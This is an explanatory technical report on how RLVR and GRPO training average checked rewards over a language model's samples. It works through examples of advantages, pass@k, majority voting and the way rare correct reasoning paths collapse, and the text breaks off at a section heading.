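# Does averaging rewards over a language model's samples reward correct answers or consistent ones?

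## How a model is trained on its own sampled answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts a question many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts more probable. RLVR suits questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics, programming and some science. It is the main method for training "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, names OpenAI's o1 and the openly released DeepSeek R1 as the first models trained successfully with it.

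This training raises the average reward, which is the share of attempts that the program marks right. Researchers disagree about what else changes when that average goes up. The disagreement is partly real, but it also arises because they average different things and use "consistency" to mean different things.

### From question to update

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. The same question can therefore get different responses, and the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses $y$ for each question $x$. Researchers call that distribution a policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

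A sample (a "rollout" in many papers) is one complete response, including its reasoning and final answer. Its reasoning path, or "chain of thought", is the sequence of steps it takes to reach that answer. An instance is one question with its own correct answer.

Lambert gives the example of adding up all the prime numbers less than 20. The response lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time, and puts 77 in a box. A text-matching rule extracts the boxed answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The sample gets a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For a programming question, the checker runs the submitted code. A function that should return Fibonacci numbers, for example, gets 1 if its output is right for 0, 1 and 10, and 0 otherwise, though some setups give partial credit. Neither checker examines how the response reached its answer.

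Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) differs from the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, mainly in how it scores responses. The older method uses a second neural network, the reward model, to estimate how much people would like a response. RLVR uses a check such as an answer key, which can exist for a sum of primes but not for "explain the concept of opportunity cost". Lambert, who was in the group that coined the term, recalls that they first meant to call it reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards. "Verifiable" fits better because it also covers programming tasks, where many different programs can pass the same unit tests.

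Training then runs in a loop. The model produces several samples for each question in a batch, the checker scores them, and an update adjusts the parameters slightly to make the high-scoring samples more likely. Later rounds often reuse the same questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on written examples goes through its data once or twice, but according to Lambert, RLVR can go through the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times, and turns behaviour that worked only occasionally into reliable behaviour.

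In symbols, let $R(x,y)$ be the checker's verdict, 1 or 0, on response $y$ to instance $x$. The pass rate is the probability that a single sample is correct:

$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_{y} R(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The sum adds up the probabilities of all the correct responses. Since every reward is 1 or 0, it also equals the average reward of a sample.

The mean reward is the pass rate averaged over the training questions $D$:

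$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[p_\theta(x)\big].$$

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) write the standard training objective in this form. They add that in practice it can leave a model with much of its probability on single outputs. The objective is a high share of correct samples, which a model can reach with one correct response or a thousand different ones, so the formula does not require this concentration.

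To raise $J$, a trainer needs to know which way to move the parameters, and the checker is no direct help: it returns a bare 1 or 0, with no slope to follow. The policy gradient gets round this. It rests on an identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, which turns the slope of an average into an average that samples can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

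The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make response $y$ more likely. Each training step draws sample responses, multiplies the term for each one by its reward, and averages the results.

With only a handful of samples, the average of these pushes is very noisy. The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline from every reward, where the baseline is an estimate of the model's typical reward on that question. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sample being scored, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because pushes multiplied by a constant average out to zero. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes a sample more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

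### One group of eight

Where does the baseline come from? In the algorithm that dominated before 2024, proximal policy optimization, it came from a further neural network, typically about as large as the model in training, which had to learn to predict scores as the training went on. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), dispensed with that network. GRPO draws a group of $G$ samples for the same question and uses the group's own average score as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

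$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the score of sample $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation.

*DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples per question and scored them with a trained reward model. In RLVR, the 0/1 checker assigns the scores $r_i$.

Take eight samples for the prime-number question, of which two end in 77 and six do not. The mean reward in the group is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct sample lies 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is

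$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.75)^2 + 6(0.25)^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433.$$

The two correct samples each get an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and the six wrong ones each get −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the advantage this way, dividing by the group size of eight when calculating the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

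For any group in which a share $p$ of the samples is correct, the same arithmetic gives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ to each correct sample and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ to each wrong one. If only one of the eight samples had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. If seven had been correct, each would have received +0.38, and the wrong one −2.65. So GRPO weights a sample most heavily when its outcome, right or wrong, is unusual for the question. Theணadvantage does not depend on how the model reached its answer. If one of the two correct samples listed the primes in the ordinary way and the other reached 77 by a route the model takes once in a thousand tries, both would still get +1.73.

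Every token in a sample gets the same number, so training treats a false step in a sample that happens to end in 77 the same as the true steps around it. GRPO also clips the updates, limiting the credit gained from changing a token's probability beyond a set ratio.

If all eight samples are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, and the advantages are again zero. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Such a group contributes nothing to the update, however much the samples differ in their reasoning.

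Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the chance that a group of $N$ samples is mixed, and so does contribute:

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

With eight samples, the chance that a group gives any signal is 90% for a question the model solves 25% of the time, but under 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. Drawing 64 samples raises the chance for the harder question to about 47%, but takes eight times as much sampling. Many teams therefore sort their questions beforehand. Lambert describes recipes that draw about 16 samples for each candidate question and keep the questions that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

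One more term often appears in the objective. The KL penalty charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training:

$$J_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = J(\theta) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The penalty is zero if the two models give every response the same probability. It grows when the trained model gives high probability to responses that are improbable under the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and estimated the penalty token by token. Many later reasoning models have no such penalty. Lambert lists Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among them, and explains that training runs had grown longer and that checked rewards had proved harder to exploit than a learned reward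 model's scores. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective itself keeps the model's distribution of responses close to its original one.

### Judging several samples together

The pass rate concerns one sample at a time. Papers on RLVR also report measures that use $k$ samples for the same instance, and these measures can move in opposite directions.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the $k$ samples is correct. With independent samples,

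$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

At a pass rate of 0.25, the chance that at least one of eight samples is correct (pass@8) is 0.90. This measure is useful when something downstream can recognise a right answer, such as a test suite that rejects bad programs. When every failure does harm, a more suitable measure is the probability that all $k$ samples are correct, $p^k$, which for the same model and eight samples is about 0.000015.

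Majority voting collects the final answers $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and returns the one that occurs most often:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

Lambert calls this vote the most naive way of combining parallel samples, and notes its use in DeepSeek R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model. Whether the vote returns the correct answer depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on the pass rate. If the correct answer, 77, has probability 0.25 and the other 0.75 goes entirely to 58, the total without the last prime, the vote will nearly always return 58. If the 0.75 is instead spread over fifteen different wrong answers, at 0.05 each, a large enough vote will return 77, even though the pass rate is still 0.25.

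Two models can also have the same mean reward over a set of questions but differ on the other measures. For example, one model might have a pass rate of 0.5 on each of two questions, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a mean reward of 0.5, but average pass@8 is 0.996 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. The chance of getting all eight samples right averages 0.004 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Knowing that training "raised the average" is therefore not enough to tell which kind of model it produced.

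### Four averages

Pass rate, population reward, continuation value and vote share are all averages, and arguments about RLVR switch between them with little warning. They differ in what varies, what stays fixed, and whether they use an answer key. In the table, $o$ is a reasoning path, $s$ is a partial solution, and $a$ is a final answer.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Formula | Answer key? |
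|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | One instance | $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x,y)]$ | Yes |
| Instances of a task | One reasoning path | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{task}}[R(x,o)]$ | Yes |
| Continuations | One instance and one partial solution | $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,s)}[R(x,y)]$ | Yes |
| Votes | One instance and one final answer | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$ | No |

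Averaging the rewards over a model's samples for a question gives its pass rate on that question. Each reward scores a response to that same question, so a wrong sample gets no credit for being the right answer to a different one.

The population reward averages a reasoning path's reward over many instances of a task, so by design a path gets credit on one question for its success on others. This treats a path as something like a method that one can apply to different questions. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, call a path *valid* if it solves some instances of the task and *correct* if it solves the particular instance at hand. In their example, comparing digits from left to right is enough to decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11, but deciding whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0 requires doing the sums first. Suppose (the proportions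 are invented) that nine questions in ten are bare comparisons and one in ten has sums. The left-to-right path then has a population reward of 0.9, even on a question with sums, where it fails. A path that always did the sums would score 1, so a high population reward doesn't show that a method is bad either.

Nobody trains a model on this number directly. Bu and colleagues use it as an idealised picture of an outcome reward model, a network that learns to predict whether a complete solution is right and then picks the best of several candidates. But a real scorer reads the question together with the solution, so it could tell a bare comparison from one with sums. Some evidence suggests that scorers make little use of the question. Xu, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the problem statement and found that the scores of leading reward models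 hardly changed. A scorer that behaves the same without the question is at least close to one that averages over questions.

Averaging over continuations gives a value to a partial solution. For example, if the model finishes a half-written solution sixteen times and twelve of the endings are right, the half-written solution has a value of 0.75. Process reward models, which score partial solutions, often learn to predict this value. It measures how often this particular model succeeds from that point, not whether the steps so far are correct, so a sound first step of a difficult proof will score badly if the model seldom completes the rest. The version in Bu and colleagues also averages over instances of the task, so it has the weakness of the population reward. The version in the table avoids this weakness because it holds the instance fixed.

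The average over votes is the share of samples that give a certain final answer. If six samples answer 58 and two answer 77, the share for 58 is 0.75. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. Some training methods reward a sample for agreeing with the majority, so in this group each sample that answers 58 would get a reward of 1 and each that answers 77 would get 0.

### Four things called consistency

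Answer agreement is how often a model's samples for one instance give the same final answer. A simple measure is the probability that two samples match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. If a model's samples give 58 three times in four and the correct answer, 77, otherwise, agreement is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. Agreement would rise to 1 if every sample gave the same answer, but the pass rate would fall to 0 if that answer were 58 and rise to 1 if it were 77. A model that is always correct on a question with a single right answer has an agreement of 1, so a rise in agreement during training is not by itself evidence that accuracy fell.

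Bu and colleagues take consistency to mean relying on the same method across questions. A model that always compares decimals from left to right is consistent in this sense, whether or not the question calls for sums. Samples for a single question cannot reveal this kind of consistency, because it describes the model's behaviour over a whole task. It also need not accompany answer agreement, since a model may apply one method so carelessly that its answers vary, or reach 77 by five different methods.

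People also use "consistency" to mean that a sample's final answer follows from its written reasoning, which this report calls reasoning-answer match. A sample that counts 1 as a prime, adds correctly and answers 78 has this match, although its answer is wrong. If a sample's reasoning reaches 76 but its final answer is 77, the checker gives it full reward because 77 is correct, despite the mismatch. Wen and colleagues count a sample as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. This is stricter than reasoning-answer match, which does not require sound reasoning.

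A related property, whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all, has turned out to be hard to measure. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a reward for such dependence, tested the existing measures by inserting one sentence that gives away the answer at different places in otherwise unchanged reasoning. The scores changed with the sentence's position, though ideally they would have stayed the same. When used as training rewards, measures based on cutting the reasoning short led models to write less informative reasoning, and one based on planting errors led them to correct themselves less. The latter result makes sense because a model that spots and repairs a planted error keeps its answer, and so looks like a model whose answer ignores the reasoning.

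The result from Xu and colleagues is more closely related to reasoning-answer match than its place in the debate would suggest. Besides removing the question, they altered numbers and disrupted the flow of the reasoning, and these two changes moved the scores a great deal. The reward models were therefore responding to whether a solution is coherent. Bu and colleagues cite this finding and infer that such reward models would favour common patterns of reasoning. The finding alone doesn't support that inference, because a rare argument can also be coherent.

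Finally, a model may give the same answer when someone rewords the question. "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" and "Add up the primes below 20" should get the same answer, and a model that answers 58 to both is consistent but wrong, since the sum is 77. Mean reward has no term that compares answers across the two wordings. If both are in the training set, they are separate instances, each with its own pass rate.

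### The claim about population rewards

This question comes from Bu and colleagues, who wrote in November 2025 that population rewards encourage consistency, meaning a preference for common reasoning paths, rather than accuracy. They were describing outcome and process reward models, whose scores they treat as averages over the instances of a task. The mean reward in RLVR is a different average, because each sample is checked against the answer key for its own question. But Bu and colleagues also argue that RLVR squeezes out rare valid paths, which they prove in a simplified model where a path's chance of being correct is proportional to its probability. They conclude that both kinds of method favour consistency over correctness. This is easy to see for a score that stays at 0.9 whatever the question, but much less obvious for a reward that goes to zero whenever the answer is wrong.

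## What the mean of checked rewards prefers

When every question has its own answer key, a wrong answer earns nothing, however common it is. The formula for the mean reward also doesn't favour consistent success on a few questions over occasional success on many, or the usual right path over a rare one. Many different models share the top score, though, and training updates tend to lead to particular ones.

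### Two models with the same mean

Suppose the earlier pair of models with equal means now answer ten questions. Model A always solves five of them and never solves the other five, while model B solves each of the ten half the time. Both have a mean reward of 0.5, even though A is more repeatable and B has wider coverage. This is because the mean is linear in the pass rates, so a gain of ten percentage points on one question exactly offsets a loss of ten points on another.

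An objective is not neutral if it applies a curved function $h$ to each pass rate before averaging. Each function in this table equals 0 at a pass rate of 0 and 1 at a pass rate of 1, so A always scores 0.5.

| Function of the pass rate | Shape | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (mean reward) | straight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\sqrt{p}$ | concave | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| $1-(1-p)^8$ (pass@8) | concave | 0.5 | 0.996 |
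| $p^2$ | convex | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $p^8$ (all eight correct) | convex | 0.5 | 0.004 |

This pattern is general and follows from Jensen's inequality. When the score averages a concave function of the pass rate, early successes on a question add more than later ones, so a model scores highest by spreading a given amount of success evenly across questions. With a convex function, later successes add more, so the model scores highest by always solving some questions and never solving the others. The logarithm of the pass rate is an extreme concave case, because a single question with a pass rate of zero makes the average minus infinity.

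### Any mix of correct paths can score 1

These functions take only the pass rate as input, so none of them depends on how a model reaches its correct answers. On a single question, the mean reward is the total probability of all correct responses, which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the model gives only correct responses. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) state as a theorem in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the global maxima include a model that always gives one correct response, a model that gives all correct responses equally often, and any mixture in between.

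When asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a model that always lists the primes and adds them in order gets the same mean reward as one that reaches 77 by five routes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) also concludes that a model that has narrowed to one correct solution gets no more reward than one that uses several, so the narrowing must come from the training process.

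### When one choice serves every question

This all assumes that the model can pick a suitable path for each question separately. What if it can't? Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that mixes several fixed policies, with weights $w_i$ that are the same for every question. Its mean reward is

$$J(w) = \sum_i w_i r_i,$$

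where $r_i$ is the reward of policy $i$ averaged over all the training questions. If each policy is a fixed way of reasoning, $r_i$ is its population reward, and here it turns up inside the mean reward of RLVR.

In the decimals example, nine questions in ten are bare comparisons and one in ten needs sums first. Suppose the model has two methods, one that is right only on the bare comparisons and one that is right only on the questions with sums. A model that chooses a method for each question can score 1. A model that uses the first method with the same probability $w$ on every question, and the second otherwise, scores $0.9w + 0.1(1-w)$. This is highest at $w=1$, where the model scores 0.9 and gets every question with sums wrong. In this restricted case, Bu and colleagues' complaint also holds for checked rewards, since raising the mean favours the widely valid method over the one that is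 right for the instance.

A language model reads the question, so its design does not restrict it in this way. But training can still act on a shared choice. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to begin its answers as either "Alice" or "Bob", with roughly equal probability. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they carried the label "Distribution: A" and refused them if they carried the label "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. The questions were identical under both labels.

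The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, on A-labelled questions only. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Accuracy on A-labelled questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65, and accuracy on B-labelled questions fell from 0.40 to zero. Because training included no B-labelled questions, keeping Bob could not raise the mean reward, and a model that became Alice under label A but stayed mixed under label B would have earned the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues built this model to fail in this way, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but doesn't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary models.

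### How the common path pulls ahead

Even on a single question, where every mix of correct paths can score 1, training need not treat the paths alike. The simplest case is a softmax policy over three responses. Each response has an adjustable number $z_i$, called a logit, and its probability is

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Let the common correct path have probability 0.40, a rare correct path 0.01, and a wrong response 0.59. The pass rate is $p = 0.41$. The slope of the pass rate with respect to each logit is

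$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(R_i - p),$$

which is the response's probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves the general version. In this example:

| Response | Probability | Advantage | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct path | 0.40 | +0.59 | 0.236 |
| Rare correct path | 0.01 | +0.59 | 0.006 |
| Wrong response | 0.59 | −0.41 | −0.242 |

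The two correct paths have the same advantage. The common one gets forty times the push because the model samples it forty times as often. If training follows these slopes continuously, the gap between the two correct logits grows at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(z_c - z_r) = (\pi_c - \pi_r)(1-p) = 0.39 \times 0.59 \approx 0.23.$$

That rate is positive as long as the common path is more probable and some samples still fail. Barzdukas and colleagues prove this for any number of equally rewarded options. The option that starts out most probable keeps becoming more probable relative to the others.

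A widening ratio doesn't mean that the rare path loses probability straight away. When the wrong response declines, it frees probability, and at first both correct paths gain. Solving the equations for this example gives the rare path's probability at each stage:

| Pass rate | Rare path |
|---|---|
| 41% | 1.00% |
| 52% | 1.03% |
| 80% | 0.84% |
| 90% | 0.63% |
| 95% | 0.46% |
| 99% | 0.21% |

The rare path's probability peaks when the pass rate is about 52%, then declines because the common path gains more probability than the wrong response loses. In the limit, the common path has all the probability. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* describes this "winner-take-all" outcome for whichever correct solution starts with the most probability.

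But training approaches the limit slowly, because the factor $(1-p)$ shrinks as the model improves, which weakens the pressure. If time is measured so that the slopes above are the initial rates of change, going from a pass rate of 41% to 90% takes about 7.5 units, and going from 90% to 99% takes another 48. This matches the 2020 convergence result, in which the shortfall from a perfect score is roughly one over the training time. Late in training, the rare path's probability shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the failure rate. For that probability to fall to 0.1%, the model would have to fail no more than about once in 450 samples.

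The early rise also depends on all the errors being the same wrong response. If the 0.59 is instead split among 59 different wrong responses with a probability of 0.01 each, the rare correct path falls from the first step. It initially falls at 8.6% per unit of time, almost as fast as each wrong response, which falls at 9.6%, because the common correct path gains so quickly that all the other responses lose probability. This case is more realistic, since a language model can go wrong in a huge number of ways.

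Averaging checked rewards does not reward a response for being common. The wrong response started as the likeliest of the three and still lost probability. If the 1% path had been the only correct one, against a single wrong response at 99%, its probability would have risen to 1 under the same equations, though it would have taken about 54 units of time to reach 50%. A rare correct path is at a disadvantage when the model can already solve the question another way.

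### The drift depends on how training changes probabilities

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a different result for GRPO. They model training with the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a response's share grows at a rate equal to its advantage:

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(R_i - p).$$

In the three-response example, both correct paths now grow at the same initial rate, 59% per unit of time. Their ratio stays at 40 to 1, so when the pass rate reaches 1, the common path has 97.6% and the rare path has 2.4%, more than double its initial share.

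Both calculations are right and raise the same objective, but they measure the size of a step differently. Ordinary gradient ascent measures how far the logits move, which brings in an extra factor of $\pi_i$ that favours likely responses. The natural gradient measures how much the probability distribution changes, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that the extra factor then cancels. So the drift toward the common path comes from the choice of coordinates as well as from the reward.

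Neither of the two describes a real language model exactly, because a language model has no separate logit for each complete solution. It builds solutions from tokens using one set of parameters, so an update that favours the common solution also changes the probability of every solution that shares its opening steps. Two correct solutions that differ only near the end may well become more likely together. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* leaves such sharing out of its analysis, along with the KL penalty, clipping and the effects of finite step size. The softmax result gives a reason to expect narrowing, but only measurements on trained models can show how much occurs.

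Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar still expect GRPO to lose diversity, but for a different reason. Training uses a finite batch of samples, and chance determines which correct paths the batch contains. Nothing in the reward restores the old proportions, so the shares of the correct paths change at random until one path or a few have taken over. Biologists call this genetic drift. It favours no path on average. In a purely neutral process, a path's chance of being the only one left equals its starting share of the correct probability. That chance is 1 in 41 for the rare path, so the common path nearly always remains, but only because its starting share was so large.

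The two routes can also work together. Lochab and colleagues ran GRPO on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability directly. When one correct output began ahead, it ended up with almost all the probability. When the three began exactly equal, chance gave one of them a lead, and the updates amplified that lead until the policy collapsed onto that output.

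### What a group of eight misses

In practice, training estimates the slopes above from a group of samples. There is a $0.99^8$, or 92%, chance that a group of eight contains no example of a path with 1% probability, in which case the path gets no direct credit. In the other 8% of groups, it gets the same advantage as any correct sample.

The small slope already accounts for this. The slope is small because the path seldom appears, and averaging over the groups with and without the path gives that same slope. Sampling does add luck, though. Over a hundred visits to the question, with eight samples each, a path that stayed at 1% would appear about eight times. A path at 0.01% would have less than an 8% chance of appearing even once, and a training run that never samples a path cannot directly reinforce it.

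Such a path seems unlikely to recover once it has become very rare on a question the model mostly solves, but Lochab and colleagues go further and call its loss irreversible. In their proof, they argue that an unsampled path loses probability at every update, because the sampled correct paths gain probability and all the probabilities must add up to 1. This doesn't always follow, because GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong samples. In the three-response example, a small update from a mixed group without the rare path raises that path's probability while the wrong response is likelier than the common path, and lowers it once the common path is likelier. Updates on other questions can also bring a path back, since the model uses the same parameters for every question.

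Drawing more samples helps, but not steadily. Plyusov and colleagues give the probability that a group of $N$ samples produces an update and yet contains no sample of a rare correct path with probability $\tau$:

$$(1-\tau)^N - (p-\tau)^N - (1-p)^N.$$

With a pass rate of 41% and a rare path at 1%, that probability is 47% for groups of two, 91% for groups of eight, 53% for groups of 64 and 8% for groups of 256. Eight is the worst size for these rates. The samples in a group of two are often both correct or both wrong, in which case nothing changes and the rare path is safe. Very large groups usually include the rare path.

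Plyusov and colleagues also simulated a softmax policy over 128,000 responses, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct response rose at every group size. They then measured how much of the original correct probability belonged to responses whose own probability had not fallen below its starting value. With small groups, much of it belonged to such responses, but the pass rate rose slowly. With intermediate groups, the pass rate rose fast and most correct responses lost probability. With groups of 131,072, more samples than there were responses, nearly all correct responses kept at least their starting probability throughout the simulation. The simulation shows that the pass rate can rise while most correct responses become less likely. It doesn't show which group size is dangerous in practice, because the boundaries between these regimes depend on the starting distribution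 and groups of 131,072 are impractical for a language model.

### How much each question counts

The updates for different questions also compete with one another, and here GRPO departs from the plain mean reward. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the average update of several algorithms in one form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,w(p_\theta(x))\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)\,\big].$$

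The weight $w(p)$ sets how much an improvement in the pass rate counts on a question whose pass rate is now $p$. For the plain mean, $w(p)=1$ everywhere. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for 0/1 rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its weight is

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This weight, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than the average pass rate. Davis and Recht (*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, 2025) and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, 2026) found this independently.

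Thrampoulidis and colleagues give a rule that covers many algorithms. Suppose that an algorithm multiplies the average push from correct samples by $\omega_+(p)$ and the average push from wrong samples by $\omega_-(p)$. With very large groups it then maximizes the average of a function $F$ with slope

$$F'(p) = \frac{\omega_+(p)}{p} + \frac{\omega_-(p)}{1-p}.$$

For GRPO both multipliers are $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the sum is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. One can also apply the rule in reverse by choosing a function first and deriving the advantages from it. For instance, $F(p) = p^q/q$ gives extra weight to hard questions if $q$ is below 1 and to easy ones if $q$ is above 1. The equivalence assumes one update per batch of samples, with no clipping or KL penalty.

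It also assumes large groups, and this matters more than one might expect. Davis and Recht derive the exact weight for a group of any size, and their formula gives the last column here:

| Pass rate | Plain mean | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 |

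In the large-group formula, a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time counts five times as much as one it answers correctly 50% of the time. With groups of eight, it counts only 1.4 times as much, because most groups for the harder question are entirely wrong and contribute nothing. In practice, GRPO is therefore closer to a rescaled plain mean than the arcsine implies.

The other odd feature is that the weights rise again for questions the model has almost solved. The effect is limited because the pass rate has little slope left there. With one right and one wrong response, the slope is $p(1-p)$. Under the plain mean, a question at 99% therefore has about 4% of the influence of a question at 50%, compared with about 20% under GRPO with large groups. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that this extra weight contributes to falling pass@k when the training set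 contains many easy questions, but does not test this.

GRPO's function, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is exactly 0.5 at a pass rate of 50%, so models A and B tie again. Some other pairs that tie under the plain mean get different scores here, because the curve is concave below 50% and convex above it. A model with a pass rate of 20% on all ten questions scores 0.295, ahead of one with 40% on five questions and zero on the rest, which scores 0.218. But a model with 80% on all ten scores 0.705, behind one with 100% on five and 60% on five, which scores 0.782. GRPO's objective thus tends to favor coverage while most samples fail and repeatability once most succeed.

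Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any curve to the straight line. Every increasing function of the pass rate has its maximum at a pass rate of 1, so a model flexible enough to answer every question perfectly ends up equally good under any of them. They compare the dispute over GRPO and the plain policy gradient to the one over loss functions for classification, none of which is best for every task. Their argument is sound for a model that can get everything right, but a model that has to do worse on one question to do better on another, like the one with a single weight for all its decimals, can end up with different pass rates under different curves.

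The choice of curve affects the rare path less. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* notes that, on a single question, multiplying the whole average update by a positive number changes its speed but not its direction. In the three-response softmax example, the idealised large-group version of GRPO therefore passes through the same states as the plain mean. Under both, the rare path is at 0.63% when the pass rate is 90% and at 0.21% when it is 99%.

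GRPO moves along that route faster than the plain mean does. The gap between the correct logits grows at a rate of 0.23 at the start, 0.09 at a pass rate of 90% and 0.01 at 99% under the plain mean, compared with 0.47, 0.30 and 0.10 under GRPO. Growth still slows under GRPO, though more gradually, as the advantage of a correct sample falls from 1.20 to 0.10 over the same stretch. Lochab and colleagues argue that the divergence speeds up as the gap widens, but this holds only while that advantage stays fixed. The F-GRPO method of Plyusov and colleagues scales down the updates on mostly solved questions, which slows the final stage, where the rare path loses most of its probability.

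## A proof that averaged rewards favour common reasoning

In the three-response example, the rare correct path received as much reward per sample as the common one and still fell behind. Bu and colleagues prove a stronger result for their model of reasoning. Training on checked rewards drives the probability of rare valid paths towards zero, and the reward on any instance that only those paths can solve also goes to zero. The core of the algebra is correct, but whether the result applies to language models depends mainly on two premises, one about which paths tend to be right and one about what the policy can take as input.

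### Likely and unlikely steps

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models a chain of thought as a walk on a graph. Each state is an assertion, such as a sentence or an equation, and each edge is a reasoning step. Easy steps, such as rearranging an expression, join states into dense clusters, while hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, are rare edges between clusters. The walk therefore usually spends a long time inside one cluster before a hard step takes it to another.

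Bu and colleagues keep the states and edges but arrange the states in $L$ layers. A path starts at a question state in the first layer, moves forward one layer at a time, and ends at an answer state in the last. The process is a Markov chain, so the next step depends only on the current state. Each state has up to $M$ likely next steps, each with a probability of order $1/M$. Any other step has a probability that is either zero or shrinks faster than $1/M^2$ as $M$ grows.

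A reasoning path is easy if the base model is likely to take every step in it, and hard if at least one step is very unlikely. Even a path that a schoolchild would find obvious counts as hard if the model rarely takes one of its steps.

The policy is a table with one logit for every pair of states in neighbouring layers, and a softmax turns the logits into step probabilities. Bu and colleagues first show that training on ordinary next-step prediction would give this table the chain's true probabilities. They then assume that the base model has learned them exactly and that reinforcement learning only changes the weights on existing edges.

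### Valid for the task, correct for the instance

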